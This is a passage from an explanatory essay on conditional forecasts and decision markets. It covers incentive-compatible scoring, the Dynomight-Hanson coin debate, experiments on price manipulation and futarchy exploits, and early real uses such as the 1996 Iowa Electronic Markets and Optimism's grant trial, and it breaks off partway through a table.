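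*Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out that the liar loses nothing on such a lie once the market is void, because bets in a void market have no financial effect. The risk is that another trader might first put the wind price back to 40%. The company would then choose wind, and the liar would lose 0.08², or about 0.006, on average. Since a successful lie gains 0.11, lying is worthwhile if the chance of success is more than about one in 18.

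### Choosing at random and dividing the score

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, solve this by giving every option some chance of being chosen and dividing each score by that chance. This is like the weighting by 1/P(B) described earlier, except that the decision-maker sets the probability and so knows it exactly. A forecaster's expected score is:

Sum over options of P(option) × [1/P(option)] × (expected score on that option)
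= sum over options of (expected score on that option)

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing them. This leaves an ordinary proper score for each option, and the forecaster maximises each expected score by reporting honestly.

Suppose the energy company picks the better-looking option 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time:

| | Honest about both | Wind understated at 32% |
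|---|---|---|
| Chance that the company picks solar | 5% | 95% |
| Expected gain from correcting solar | 0.05 × 20 × 0.111 = 0.111 | 0.95 × 1.05 × 0.111 = 0.111 |
| Expected loss from the lie about wind | 0 | 0.05 × 20 × 0.006 = 0.006 |
| Total | 0.111 | 0.105 |

Steering the company towards solar no longer earns the trader anything, and the lie about wind now has a cost.

Every option needs some chance of being chosen, however small. If two forecasters disagree only about an option that the decision-maker will never choose, any given report has the same expected score for both. The same report is therefore best for both, but it can't be honest for both. The decision-maker doesn't have to announce the exact probabilities in advance, as long as forecasters trust that none of them will be zero.

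The price of this is that payments become very large. An option with a 5% chance pays 20 times the usual score when it comes up, and one with a 1% chance pays 100 times. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, work out who bears the risk. In their numerical example, a trader moves the forecast for one option from 50% to 88% and for another from 50% to 27%. If the first option has a 5% chance of being chosen, and the organiser pays $100 per unit of logarithmic score, the largest possible losses are:

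| Method | Trader | Organiser |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone settles up after the outcome | $2,870 | $1,130 |
| The trader buys claims in advance | $205 | $3,790 |

In the second method, a winning claim on the unlikely option pays 20 times its usual value. The trader can lose only the purchase price, but the organiser can't know its largest loss in advance, because traders may buy as many claims as they like.

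The decision-maker must also be willing to choose an option that looks worse. The energy company would lose little by this, since a 5% chance of taking an option that is seven points worse makes the outcome about a third of a point worse on average. But a laboratory shouldn't start a training run that its forecasters think is dangerous just to find out whether they were right. The method also works only if forecasters believe the decision-maker would go through with the worse-looking option. They might not believe a laboratory that promised to start such a run, and Congress can't make a promise of this kind at all.

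It is less clear how much harm the fixed rule does in practice. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022), simulated agents saw balls drawn from two urns and reported the chance that each urn was of the desired type. They learned by trial and error which reports earned the highest rewards. When the decision-maker chose partly at random, the agents soon learned to report accurately. When it always took the urn that the forecasts favored, they learned to manipulate the forecasts, yet the decisions were often surprisingly good. A market could therefore help identify the best option even if its probabilities are wrong.

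### Paying for a recommendation

If the decision-maker needs only to know what to do, a single adviser and a lopsided scoring rule are enough. Suppose the adviser recommends an option, reports a probability r that it will turn out well, and receives 2r − r² units if it does and −r² if it doesn't. If the adviser's true belief is p:

Expected payment = p(2r − r²) − (1 − p)r²
= p² − (r − p)²

As with the Brier score, the adviser does best by reporting r = p. The adviser's expected score is then p², which rises with the chance of success. The expected Brier score, by contrast, is best when the result is easy to predict, whether good or bad. In the committee example, the adviser expects a score of 0.49 for recommending no statute and 0.0025 for recommending the bill.

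Othman and Sandholm found rules of this kind for decisions with one good and one bad outcome, and Chen and colleagues generalised them. Offering the adviser a share of the profits is simpler and also produces the right recommendation, but it gives the adviser no reason to state an honest probability. Neither approach encourages honesty about the options the adviser rejects, so a reader couldn't use the forecasts to compare a world with a statute to one without. The decision-maker also has to know what counts as success, and members of Congress don't agree on whether they want computing power to double.

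Chen and colleagues left open how to reward several advisers. *Joint Scoring Rules* gives one answer, which is to have at least two forecasters compete for a fixed total reward, so that one's gain is another's loss. The decision-maker then takes the option that received the best forecast from any of them. The paper proves that in equilibrium this leads to the best option and an honest forecast for it. A forecaster doesn't gain by steering the decision towards a predictable option, because that option is easier for the rival to predict too. That reasoning is most convincing if the forecasters know the same things, as two copies of an AI forecaster might. A forecaster who knows much more than their rival about one option still has a reason to want it chosen.

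### Forecasters with a stake in the decision

All these rules assume forecasters care only about their pay. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely, in which case it will move to a banquet hall owned by the weather forecaster's relative. Suppose the mayor books the hall if the chance of rain is at least 40%, and the booking is worth $5 to the forecaster. If the forecaster believes the chance is 35% and is paid by Brier score at $100 per unit, saying 40% costs 25 cents on average and gains $5.

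Boutilier proposes subtracting the forecaster's private benefit from their pay. If the mayor deducts $5 whenever the ceremony moves indoors, the forecaster no longer cares where it takes place, and an ordinary proper score encourages honesty. The forecaster may refuse this deal. To guarantee participation, the mayor may have to offer extra pay as large as the benefit the forecaster could have gained from the decision.

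The mayor probably won't know the exact benefit. If the mayor knows it to within a range $1 wide and always deducts the midpoint, the forecaster can gain at most $1 by lying. At $100 per unit of score, that gain makes it worthwhile to shift the forecast by at most ten points. The forecaster would therefore lie only when the true chance was within ten points of the mayor's threshold, where choosing the wrong venue does the least harm. Keeping the threshold secret also weakens the temptation to lie but doesn't remove it.

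A rain forecast is easier to score than a forecast of chip sales under a statute, because the mayor can find out whether it rained wherever the ceremony was held. With a conditional forecast, the forecaster may have a stake in the decision, and the decision also determines which forecast anyone can check.

### Scoring against a proxy

Another approach is to score forecasts against something the decision doesn't affect. In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023), the decision-maker privately holds evidence about an option, such as the result of a small trial, and forecasters predict what it shows. The decision-maker scores the forecasts against the evidence, combines the two, and always takes the option that then looks best. A decision-maker without such evidence can pay one adviser a share of the profits to provide it, or collect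 it from two people and reward them when they agree, with a penalty for agreeing blindly.

The proxy has to be informative, and forecasters' errors must not be linked to errors in the proxy. The decision-maker also has to report it honestly, and whoever supplies it must not collude with the forecasters. Even if all these conditions hold, a noisy proxy makes skill much harder to detect. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, the evidence is favourable two thirds of the time for a good option and one third of the time for a bad one. A forecaster who thinks a good outcome has a 70% chance should therefore put the chance of favourable evidence at 57%, and one who thinks a good outcome has a 50% chance should put it at 50%. The 20-point difference between them shrinks to less than seven points. By the earlier formula, telling them apart would take roughly ten times as many questions.

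### Two coins

In 2025, Dynomight and Hanson argued over whether a decision market can pick the wrong option even when its traders know the odds. Dynomight imagined two coins. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B is rigged to give the same result every time, with a 59% chance that the result is heads. People trade contracts on each coin that pay $1 for heads. The organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, and everyone who bet on the other coin gets their money back.

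Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but a trader may sensibly pay more for coin B. If other traders discover that B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organiser will flip it and the trader will win. If they discover that it always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organiser won't flip it and the trader will get a refund.

Bolton Bailey, a user of Manifold, set up this market and promised to reveal the truth about coin B 24 hours before trading closed. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, the price of coin B soon rose to about 90%, and it stayed far above coin A's even after another user created extra markets to try to correct it. That is a reasonable price under these rules. Suppose there is some chance, e, that the market will end up choosing the wrong coin after the announcement:

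Price of B = 0.59(1 − e) / [0.59(1 − e) + 0.41e]

The price is 90% if e is about 14%, and 100% if mistakes are impossible. Anyone who read the 90% price as coin B's chance of landing heads would be wrong by 31 percentage points.

The newsletter's author thought this was a flaw in one artificial design. Real policies don't come with exact odds, and nobody promises to reveal a policy's true effects the day before a vote.

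Dynomight acknowledged that the prices were right by the time Bailey's market closed, because the truth about coin B was out. But Dynomight also described a version in which the price can still be wrong at the moment of decision. Every day, the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. On a 1, trading ends immediately. On a 2, the organiser reveals the truth about coin B. Trading is therefore equally likely to end before the announcement or after it. If B has the higher price until then:

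| What happens | Chance | Result for someone holding B |
|---|---|---|
| Trading ends first | 50% | The organiser flips B, which has a 59% chance of heads |
| Announcement first, B always lands heads | 29.5% | The organiser flips B and it lands heads |
| Announcement first, B always lands tails | 20.5% | Refund |

Price of B = (0.50 × 0.59 + 0.295) / (0.50 + 0.295) = 0.74

If trading ends first, the organiser flips B because its price is 74 cents and A's is 60. That mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but the organiser would still flip B if coin A landed heads 70% of the time, and the mistake would then lower the chance by 11 points.

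Hanson agreed that both versions give badly biased prices, but blamed the order of events. In each, the truth about coin B can come out after traders set a price and before the organiser chooses, which causes the decision selection bias described earlier. His remedy is a separate market just before each possible decision. A bet on B would then count only if the organiser flipped it straight away, so it would be worth 59 cents. This works for the coins, but it is harder when the information comes from the trading itself, as it should in a useful market. Suppose a bent coin is equally likely to have a 20% or a 60% chance of heads, and the organiser will flip it only if the price closes above 50 cents. Someone who knows nothing more thinks heads has a 40% chance. But if other traders can tell which kind of coin it is, the bet will stand only for the better kind, so the contract is worth 60 cents.

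### The bid that triggers the action

Several readers objected that this reasoning fails for the trader who pushes the price over the threshold. If nobody has examined the bent coin and a trader bids it up from 49 cents to 51, the organiser will flip it because of that bid, not because someone had discovered it was a good coin. The trader will have paid 51 cents for a 40% chance. A sensible trader would therefore make an option the favourite only if they thought it deserved to be.

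If this is right, the prices of unlikely options may be much too high, but the winning option will usually be the best one. One reader gave the example of a market in cancer treatments that includes amputating a leg, which is the right treatment only if later tests give a very unusual result. Traders can safely bid up amputation while it is unlikely to win, because they get a refund unless the tests give that result. If it looked likely to win before the tests, they would sell.

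The objection is good when nothing more will come out before the decision. With Dynomight's random deadline, it fails. Suppose coin A is at 60 cents, and a trader pays 65 for coin B and so makes it the favourite. If trading ends first, the trader loses an average of six cents. If the announcement comes first, the trader gains 35 cents when B always lands heads and gets a refund when it doesn't:

Expected profit = 0.50 × (−6) + 0.295 × 35 = 7.3 cents

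So a bidder can profit by making the worse coin the favourite if enough information may still arrive. Dynomight accepted that someone who knows their bid is the last should bid honestly, but worried that everyone would then wait until the last moment to bid.

### No payout formula fixes it

Dynomight also offered a proof that changing the payouts can't solve the problem. The organiser may use any formula that depends on what a trader paid, the closing price and the outcome, as long as it refunds everyone when the price closes below a set threshold. Now take two traders with these beliefs about a coin:

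| | First trader | Second trader |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the price closes above the threshold | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of heads if it does | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of heads if it doesn't | 20% | 50% |
| Overall chance of heads if someone flips the coin regardless | 40% | 55% |

The traders disagree only about cases in which both get a refund, so they expect the same return under every formula and will pay the same price. That price can't equal both one trader's 40% and the other's 55%.

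The proof assumes that the two traders agree completely about what happens above the threshold, including how likely each closing price is and the chance of heads at each. Dynomight first assumed only that they agreed on the average chance of heads, then corrected the proof after a reader noticed the gap. The proof closely resembles the argument Chen and colleagues used to show that every option needs some chance of being chosen. Dynomight's theorem doesn't apply to their remedy, which drops the assumption that a refund is guaranteed below the threshold.

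The theorem also has limited bearing on decisions, because it covers only one market with a fixed threshold. It shows that the price can't always match a trader's overall belief, but a decision-maker comparing two markets needs only the better option to have the higher price. A reader made this point to Dynomight, who replied with the two-coin example. That example shows that the prices can be in the wrong order, but only under particular assumptions about what traders will learn and when.

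### Approval as good news

The coins rely on a secret that someone reveals. A critic of futarchy argued in 2026 that traders can create the same problem by themselves, because their prices reflect what they infer about the world from a policy's approval as well as what they expect the policy to do. The critic's example is a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square, which would do slightly more harm than good. If traders believe that the public approves such luxuries only when the economy is strong, they will expect high national welfare in worlds with the statue.

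Say welfare will be 100 in good times and 50 in bad times, each equally likely, and the statue reduces it by 2. Traders think there is an 80% chance of approval in good times and 20% in bad times:

Welfare if approved = 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 − 2 = 88
Welfare if rejected = 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 60

The market would approve the statue by a margin of 28. It would reject a bailout that would raise welfare by 5 if traders associated the bailout with bad times as strongly as they associate the statue with good times, because the prices would be 65 for approval and 90 for rejection. The critic calls futarchy parasitic because traders profit from betting on the economy while the public suffers from the bad policies that result. Deciding 5% of cases by a coin flip would hardly help, since it would only lower the statue's margin to 26.5.

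The argument is weaker close to the decision. Once the statue is certain to win, its approval is no longer evidence about the economy, and traders should sell the "approved" claims down to 73, the average of 100 and 50 minus the cost of the statue. A trader could then buy "rejected" claims, starting at 60, until their price passed 73. The market would then reject the statue and the "rejected" claims would pay out 75 on average, so the trader would profit from preventing the mistake.

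This correction works only if a trader has enough money and traders have little left to learn from one another. The critic expects the bias to last because someone with good news about the economy will buy only "approved" claims, since "rejected" ones would tie up money and probably end in a refund. The news would then affect only the "approved" price. An organiser could reduce this bias by also running an ordinary market on welfare, where no bets are refunded. People with news about the economy would do better to trade there, and that market's price would help everyone else value both branches.

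The critic accepts that counting bets only when a lottery makes the decision would remove the bias if nobody acted on the prices. But the critic says outsiders would have little reason to correct a bad price in a market that counts one time in 200. A reader suggested letting traders put up lottery claims instead of cash. A claim that pays $1 only in that one case in 200 should cost about half a cent, so a trader could back a $1 bet without locking up a dollar. That would remove most of the interest cost described earlier, though the expected profit from each bet would still be tiny.

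### Forecasts that policymakers merely read

Congress doesn't follow the higher of two forecasts. A conditional forecast about AI might sway a few members or none, and nobody measures how much. This makes lying for the sake of a better score much less tempting. In the AI example, the forecaster expects a Brier penalty of 0.21 without a statute and 0.25 with one, so they might exaggerate the harm of a statute by giving A (computing power doubles) a 40% chance with one instead of 50%. With a 40% chance of a statute:

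Honest: 0.60 × 0.21 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.226
Exaggerated, with no influence: 0.60 × 0.21 + 0.40 × 0.26 = 0.230
Exaggerated, if it cuts the chance of a statute to 32%: 0.68 × 0.21 + 0.32 × 0.26 = 0.226

The forecast would have to shift the chance of a statute by eight percentage points for the lie to break even, and few forecasts influence Congress that much.

A personal stake matters far more. Suppose the forecaster works for a chip maker, earns $100 per unit of Brier score and would lose $1 million if a statute passed. The exaggeration costs the forecaster 40 cents on average, but would be worth $1 if it reduced the chance of a statute by one in a million. Boutilier's remedy would require the organiser to collect $1 million from the forecaster if no statute passed, which nobody would agree to. It is more practical to make forecasters disclose their interests and to publish a separate average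 for those who have none.

Dividing scores by the probability of each branch won't restore forecasters' incentive to be honest here either. The method requires the probability that policymakers will choose each option after seeing the forecasts, and Congress doesn't set one. A market price for the condition, the substitute suggested earlier, would only be an estimate and could be badly wrong for an unlikely branch, where the weights are largest.

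Influence also distorts the records of honest forecasters. Suppose a forecaster issues 100 warnings, each giving a 70% chance that releasing a particular AI model will cause a serious incident. Half rest on strong evidence and would prove right 90% of the time. The other half rest on weak evidence and would prove right 50% of the time, so 70% is correct on average. The companies cancel 40 of the releases with strong evidence against them and 10 of the others. Of the 50 models they release, 29 cause an incident, or 58%. The forecaster looks overconfident because the companies acted mostly on the warnings backed by strong evidence, and the organiser annulled the forecasts for the cancelled releases.

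An organiser can discourage forecasters from slanting their answers to influence a decision by keeping some forecasts sealed until after it is made. Sealed forecasts can't influence the decision, but they also can't help the people making it. A compromise is to divide the forecasters at random, publish one group's answers and seal the other's. If the published group consistently gave more extreme answers, that would suggest its members were trying to influence the decision. To measure whether they succeeded, the organiser would need many similar decisions, such as which models a company tests for an extra month, and could send the forecasts to a random half of the decision-makers. Policymakers might be more willing to accept this than randomising the decisions, because people would still use their own judgement to decide.

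## Manipulating conditional markets

A chip maker that wants Congress to reject a statute could tell its forecaster to exaggerate, but on a platform like Metaculus that would change only one forecast among many. In a market, the company could buy enough tickets to change the published price. A manipulator could also interfere with the condition, the outcome or the resolver.

| Target | What a manipulator might do in the AI example |
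|---|---|
| Price | Bet heavily that computing power won't double if there is a statute, so that a statute looks harmful |
| Condition | Lobby for a statute to get a refund on a losing "no statute" bet |
| Outcome | Delay chip deliveries from December 2027 to January 2028, so that 2028's sales are more likely to be twice 2027's |
| Resolver | Pay a panel member to rule that a weak statute doesn't count |

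Anyone with money can try to move a market's price, while few people can influence Congress, chip deliveries or a panel's ruling. Nearly all the experiments on manipulation are about prices.

### How a manipulator can make a price more accurate

Someone who pays 70 cents for a ticket worth 50 loses an average of 20 cents to the seller. Defenders of prediction markets argue that this profit attracts people who know what the ticket is worth, and that their trades push the price back toward 50 cents. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, model traders who know that a manipulator may be present but not which price the manipulator wants. These traders allow for the manipulator's likely aim, so on average that aim has no effect on the price. More uncertainty about the aim can even make prices more accurate, because it makes research more profitable, so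 traders do more of it.

Hanson, Oprea and David Porter ran a laboratory test of manipulation in 2006. According to *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011), they had people trade an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half the traders learned one of the two amounts it would not pay and half learned the other, so together they had enough information to work out its value. In the manipulation sessions, some traders also earned a bonus that rose with the median price. The other traders knew which way these manipulators wanted to push the price and allowed for it, and prices were no less accurate. A 2007 experiment by Oprea and colleagues added observers, who watched the trading and guessed whether an asset would pay 0 or 100. Manipulators earned more when more observers guessed a particular answer, but they didn't make the observers any less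 accurate.

In both experiments, manipulators paid for their own bad trades. Deck and colleagues removed that cost by paying manipulators only when forecasters watching the market invested in the wrong result. The manipulators also knew the asset's true value and had plenty of cash, while ordinary traders had a clue that was right two times in three. The manipulators destroyed the information in the prices and misled the forecasters, although offers that nobody had accepted remained informative. Deck and colleagues deliberately favoured the manipulators and ran only one session of each version, so the result shows that such manipulation can work but not how often it would. It is still the closest laboratory parallel to a conditional market in which a manipulator expects a refund.

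### Pushing the price in 817 markets

It is hard to learn much from real attempts at manipulation, because nobody knows what the price would have been otherwise. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, solved this problem by randomizing their bets. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they studied 817 play-money markets on Manifold, many of them about AI. They raised the price by five percentage points in some, lowered it by five in others, and left the rest alone. Other traders only partly closed the resulting ten-point gap between the raised and lowered groups.

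| Time since the bet | Gap between the groups | Share of the push reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Prices recovered faster in busier markets. After a week, traders had reversed 33% of the push in markets with at least the median number of traders and 17% in the others. The figures were 47% for questions that also appeared on Metaculus and 23% for those that didn't, probably because traders could compare the price with another forecast. The evidence for these differences (p = 0.06 and 0.10) is weaker than for the main result, and the markets may have differed in other ways.

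Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market that would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's currency (worth $2 in charitable donations) to move. They then repeated the experiment in 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars, with pushes of four points that cost an average of $16. Traders again reversed part of the push, but a gap remained on each of the six days with full data. These results don't show that anyone could do the same in a market with millions of dollars at stake, but they are quite relevant to conditional questions about AI, many of which attract few traders.

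### Suspicion without manipulation

A price can also become useless because people stop trusting it. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan had eight people trade while four managers watched the prices. One of three possible states was true, and each state had its own security. The managers then voted for one of three policies or for the status quo. The policy that matched the true state earned each manager 400 units, a wrong policy cost 400, and the status quo earned 100. Following the market therefore had a higher expected payoff than the status quo if the market's favourite state had more than a 62.5% chance of being true.

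In some rounds, two of the traders earned 1,000 units if the managers chose a particular wrong policy. In half the sessions, everyone knew which rounds these were. In the others, people knew only that there was a 50% chance of manipulators.

| | Highest price was on the true state | Managers followed the highest price |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulators, and everyone knew | 93% | 89% |
| No manipulators, but people suspected them | 95% | 76% |
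| Manipulators, and everyone knew | 75% | 59% |
| Manipulators, but people only suspected them | 68% | 58% |

Suspicion alone made managers less willing to follow market prices, even though the prices were still right 95% of the time. Their votes earned an average of 237 units, but they could have earned 374 by always following the market. With manipulators present, following the market would still have beaten the status quo on average, but the managers voted against the market so often that they would have done better to ignore it.

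Accusing someone else of manipulation costs nothing and could be enough to discredit an accurate price, so a lobbyist who dislikes the price may not need to move it.

### What refunds do to the cost

Conditional markets make manipulation cheaper because the manipulator gets their money back if the condition fails. Suppose computing power has a 50% chance of doubling if a statute passes, and a manipulator wants to hold the market price of that outcome at 30 cents. They offer 70 cents for each ticket that pays $1 if computing power doesn't double, and other traders take the other side of 100,000 tickets at 30 cents each. If a statute passes, the manipulator loses an average of 20 cents a ticket, or $20,000. If no statute passes, everyone gets a refund.

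The other traders' expected profit equals the manipulator's expected loss, but they also give up interest on their $30,000. As before, the table assumes that they could earn 4% a year elsewhere and would wait one year for a refund or two years for a result.

| Chance of a statute | Manipulator's expected loss on the bets | Interest the other traders give up | Other traders' expected profit after interest |
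|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $20,000 | $2,400 | $17,600 |
| 50% | $10,000 | $1,800 | $8,200 |
| 5% | $1,000 | $1,300 | −$300 |

When a statute has a 5% chance, the other traders would do better not to trade, even if they know the price is off by 20 points. The manipulator could then hold the price at 30 cents with far fewer tickets. The manipulator also gives up interest, about $2,900 on the full $70,000. If the platform paid interest on refundable stakes, distorting the price would cost the manipulator only $1,000, but the other traders could again expect to profit from correcting it.

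In this example, the manipulator has to tie up more money than the people betting against them. Someone who raises a low price has to tie up less than their opponents. At a price of 20 cents, a bet that computing power will double ties up 20 cents and a bet that it won't ties up 80. Maresca gives this imbalance as a reason distant markets drift towards 50%.

A manipulator can also get a refund if the manipulation works. If a low "statute" price persuades Congress not to legislate, the organiser annuls the bets that lowered the price. An opponent of regulation therefore has an incentive to push down the "statute" price, and a supporter has an incentive to push down the "no statute" price.

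Experiments on decision markets suggest that outside interests matter more than the refund. In *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, 398 people traded alone on two urns, each with either 32 or 68 black balls out of 100. They knew the contents and earned money only from trading. When the higher price decided which urn would count, prices favoured the worse urn about 22% of the time, compared with 17% to 19% when prices did not affect the choice. The difference disappeared in a second experiment, in which each person shared the market with another trader.

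That is reassuring only about traders who don't care which option wins. In another laboratory experiment, Gimpel and Teschner's *Collective Intelligence in Market-Based Social Decision Making* (2013) found that people with a stake in the decision manipulated prices, and that the decisions got worse. Their follow-up, *Market-Based Collective Intelligence in Enterprise 2.0 Decision Making* (2014), reports that manipulation destroyed only some of the information in prices, and that the amount depended on how the decision-maker used them.

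### Proposals that profit from their own approval

Some organisations that issue crypto tokens use futarchy to decide how to spend their money, comparing the token's price if a proposal passes with its price if the proposal fails. The person who wrote the proposal may be asking for a large payment, and can trade too.

*Manipulation resistance of futarchy*, a question on an internet forum, raises the basic problem that someone who gains b from a decision can buy n tickets, each worth v, at up to v + b/n each without losing money overall. Other traders can stop them only by selling so many tickets that b no longer covers their losses on the tickets.

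*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a 2026 post on an Ethereum research forum, describes five ways to exploit such a system. Its examples are hypothetical and assume that a proposal passes if the "pass" price is at least 2% above the "fail" price.

| Weakness | Example | Suggested safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Optional delivery | A proposer collects $300,000 for arranging a partnership, but does the work only if traders resist strongly | Contracts that make delivery compulsory |
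| Too few sellers | A proposer asks for $1 million for useless consulting, and few token holders want to sell | Let people who own no tokens bet against the proposal |
| Convenient timing | A proposer seeks $600,000 for a marketing campaign before anyone knows whether it will include a valuable deal | Decide some cases at random, and reject proposals that hide important information |
| Vagueness | A proposer keeps the terms of a $750,000 package secret, so sceptics worry that it is better than it looks | Reject vague proposals before trading starts |
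| Threats | A supplier says it will withdraw its services unless it gets an overpriced $500,000 contract | Reject or penalise proposals that come with threats |

In the consulting example, the token would be worth 98 cents if the proposal passed, and the proposer has to hold the price at $1.02. If other traders sell 10 million tokens at that price, the proposer loses $400,000 on them but receives $1 million. The scheme becomes unprofitable only if the other traders sell more than 25 million tokens. If the proposal fails, the proposer gets a refund and loses only the cost of submitting it.

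In the partnership example, the work would cost the proposer $180,000. Without it, the token would be worth three cents less than the price the proposer has to defend. If other traders sell four million tokens, defending the price costs $120,000, so the proposer skips the work and keeps the payment. If they sell ten million, defending the price without doing the work would cost $300,000, so the proposer does the work, which makes the tokens worth what the proposer paid for them.

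A proposed marketing campaign has a 20% chance of being worth $1.2 million and is otherwise worth $100,000, so its average value is $280,000 less than its cost. But the proposer is deliberately using decision selection bias. If the proposal is likely to pass only after good news about the campaign, the "pass" price will mostly reflect the $1.2 million outcome.

One reader replied that the danger was more theoretical than practical, because approving one bad payment would lead traders to expect others and mark the token down by far more than the payment cost. They said they would discount their own organisation's token by 5% to 10% if it hired an overpaid developer at a direct cost of 1% or 2%. The post's author answered that the market judges each proposal separately, so approving one doesn't make the next more likely to pass. The reader's argument is plausible for blatant theft, but it doesn't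 help much against a vague proposal that might be good. Neither side offered data on how often such attacks succeed.

### Who might distort a forecast about AI

AI companies and chip makers that oppose a statute would gain from a price suggesting that it would halt growth in computing power. A price suggesting that it would do no harm would help campaigners for a statute, and large developers who expect it to burden smaller rivals more. A company that expects a statute to cost it $1 million would break even on an expected trading loss of $10,000 if the distorted price cut the chance of a statute by one percentage point. If the expected loss were $1,000, a cut of a tenth of a point would be enough, but the company would waste its money if Congress ignored the price.

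An AI company could also make a threat like the supplier's by announcing that it will move its data centres abroad if Congress passes a statute. If traders believed the company, the price would fall without any manipulative trading. The lower price would be an accurate forecast, but Congress would be treating the threat as if it were evidence about the law.

Unpaid forecasts have different weaknesses. On Metaculus, the only penalty for a false forecast is a worse score, and nobody earns money by correcting it. But the platform uses a median, which limits how far one person can move the result, however rich they are. Suppose five panellists say 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60%. If the panellist at 60% says 0% instead, the median falls from 50% to 45%, while the average falls from 50% to 38%. To move the median further, a manipulator needs more people, or more fake accounts on an open platform, rather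 than more money as in a market. An organiser can choose the members of a small panel and ask about conflicts of interest, but bribing two of the five could be cheaper than moving a busy market.

### Safeguards

**More traders and money** seem to help, but perhaps not enough. Rasooly and Rozzi found that even in the quarter of Manifold markets with the most traders, traders had reversed only 37% of the push after a week. They suspect that a push might last longer in a very large market, because it would cost more to undo and other traders might assume that someone who bet so much knew something. For conditional markets, a subsidy would have to be large enough to make up for the chance of a refund.

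**Averaging prices over time** makes it harder for a manipulator to change a decision at the last minute. Moving a price by 20 points for the final hour of a week moves the week's average by only 0.12 points. Someone who starts earlier can still succeed. In the Manifold experiment, the average over the first week would still have included about four of the five points. An average also responds slowly to real news, so it suits a question about a distant statute better than one about a vote the next day.

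**Disclosing positions** would show whether a few people with an interest in the decision were keeping a price high. None of these experiments tested disclosure directly. Choo and colleagues found that managers chose the right policy in 59% of rounds when everyone knew manipulators were present and in 43% when people only suspected it, but a warning is much less informative than a list of who owns what. Publishing unaccepted offers may also help, since they stayed informative in the experiment by Deck and colleagues even when prices did not.

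**Gatekeepers** can exclude traders with a conflict of interest and reject vague questions or proposals that come with threats. A trusted gatekeeper might also reduce the suspicion that made managers ignore good prices. But *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* concedes that gatekeepers could approve their own harmful proposals and block everyone else's. A market on AI regulation would need gatekeepers who don't trade in it or work for the affected companies, and they should publish their reasons for every rejection.

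Publishing an independent forecast beside the price may be the easiest protection against manipulation. It would give traders and policymakers something to compare the price with, as Metaculus forecasts did for some of the Manifold markets. On an unlikely branch, traders have little reason to correct a false price, so a panel's median forecast might be the only sign of the error.

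## What conditional and decision markets have shown in use

Protecting a conditional price from manipulation is worthwhile only if the price is informative. Few conditional or decision markets have run outside the laboratory, and fewer have produced scorable results. Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* apparently still has no published analysis of its accuracy.

### The Republican nomination in 1996

In February 1996, the Iowa Electronic Markets, a university exchange where people trade for real money, opened a market on how Bill Clinton would do against each possible Republican opponent. The contracts came in pairs, as Berg and Rietz (2003) describe in *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems*. If the Republicans nominated Bob Dole, one contract in the Dole pair paid $1 times his share of the two-party vote, and the other paid $1 times Clinton's share. If they nominated someone else, both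 contracts expired worthless, with no refund.

As with Hanson's claims on combinations of events, dividing one price by another gives the conditional forecast. With invented prices of 38 cents for the Dole contract and 42 cents for the Clinton one:

Chance that Dole is the nominee = 0.38 + 0.42 = 80%
Dole's share of the vote if nominated = 0.38 / 0.80 = 47.5%

Over 39 days, traders on average expected Clinton to beat Dole by 5.2 percentage points. Clinton won by 9.2 in November, so traders had the right winner about eight months ahead but underestimated the margin by four points. A forecast of a tie would have missed by 9.2. Berg and Rietz don't compare the conditional forecast with polls from the same weeks, though they cite earlier work in which Iowa's ordinary election markets did better than polls.

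They also argue that the Republicans could have used these prices to choose a stronger candidate. On average, the other candidates were forecast to beat Clinton by 0.9 points, about six points better than the forecast for Dole. But only the Dole contracts paid out, so nobody knows whether the forecasts for the others were accurate.

There are reasons to doubt these forecasts. Traders exchanged fewer than 9,000 contracts, each paying at most $1. By the time Lamar Alexander left the race on 6 March, Dole had a better than 90% chance of the nomination, which left less than ten cents for all the other pairs combined. If the two contracts in a pair cost two cents each, the forecast is a tie, but a one-cent rise in the Republican contract changes it to a 20-point Republican win.

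Decision selection bias may also have made the other candidates look stronger than they were. By March, Steve Forbes could have become the nominee only after a surge in support, so traders would have been right to expect him to do well in November if he were nominated. But party leaders would not have produced that surge by giving him the nomination.

The evidence on Colin Powell, a retired general who considered running, comes from two ordinary markets, one on whether anyone would place his name in nomination at the Republican convention and the other on who would win the election. Clinton's price jumped on 8 November 1995, the day Powell announced that he would not run. That is better evidence of an effect than a correlation over several months, because other causes are less likely to explain a jump on that day. However, the line that Berg and Rietz fitted to the two prices implies that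 Clinton's chance of winning was only about four points lower if Powell's nomination was certain than if it was impossible.

### Optimism's grants

In 2025, Optimism, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, tested futarchy as a way to choose which projects should get grants. The goal was to increase Optimism and related networks' "total value locked", the dollar value of the assets users have deposited in projects there. Traders forecast how much this value would grow for each of 22 projects between 20 March and 12 June if the project received 100,000 OP, Optimism's cryptocurrency. The five projects with the highest forecasts got the grant. Optimism's grants council, which normally makes these decisions, ranked the same 22 projects separately.

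Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* gives the ten highest forecasts:

| Project | Forecast growth | Council's rank | Who awarded the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
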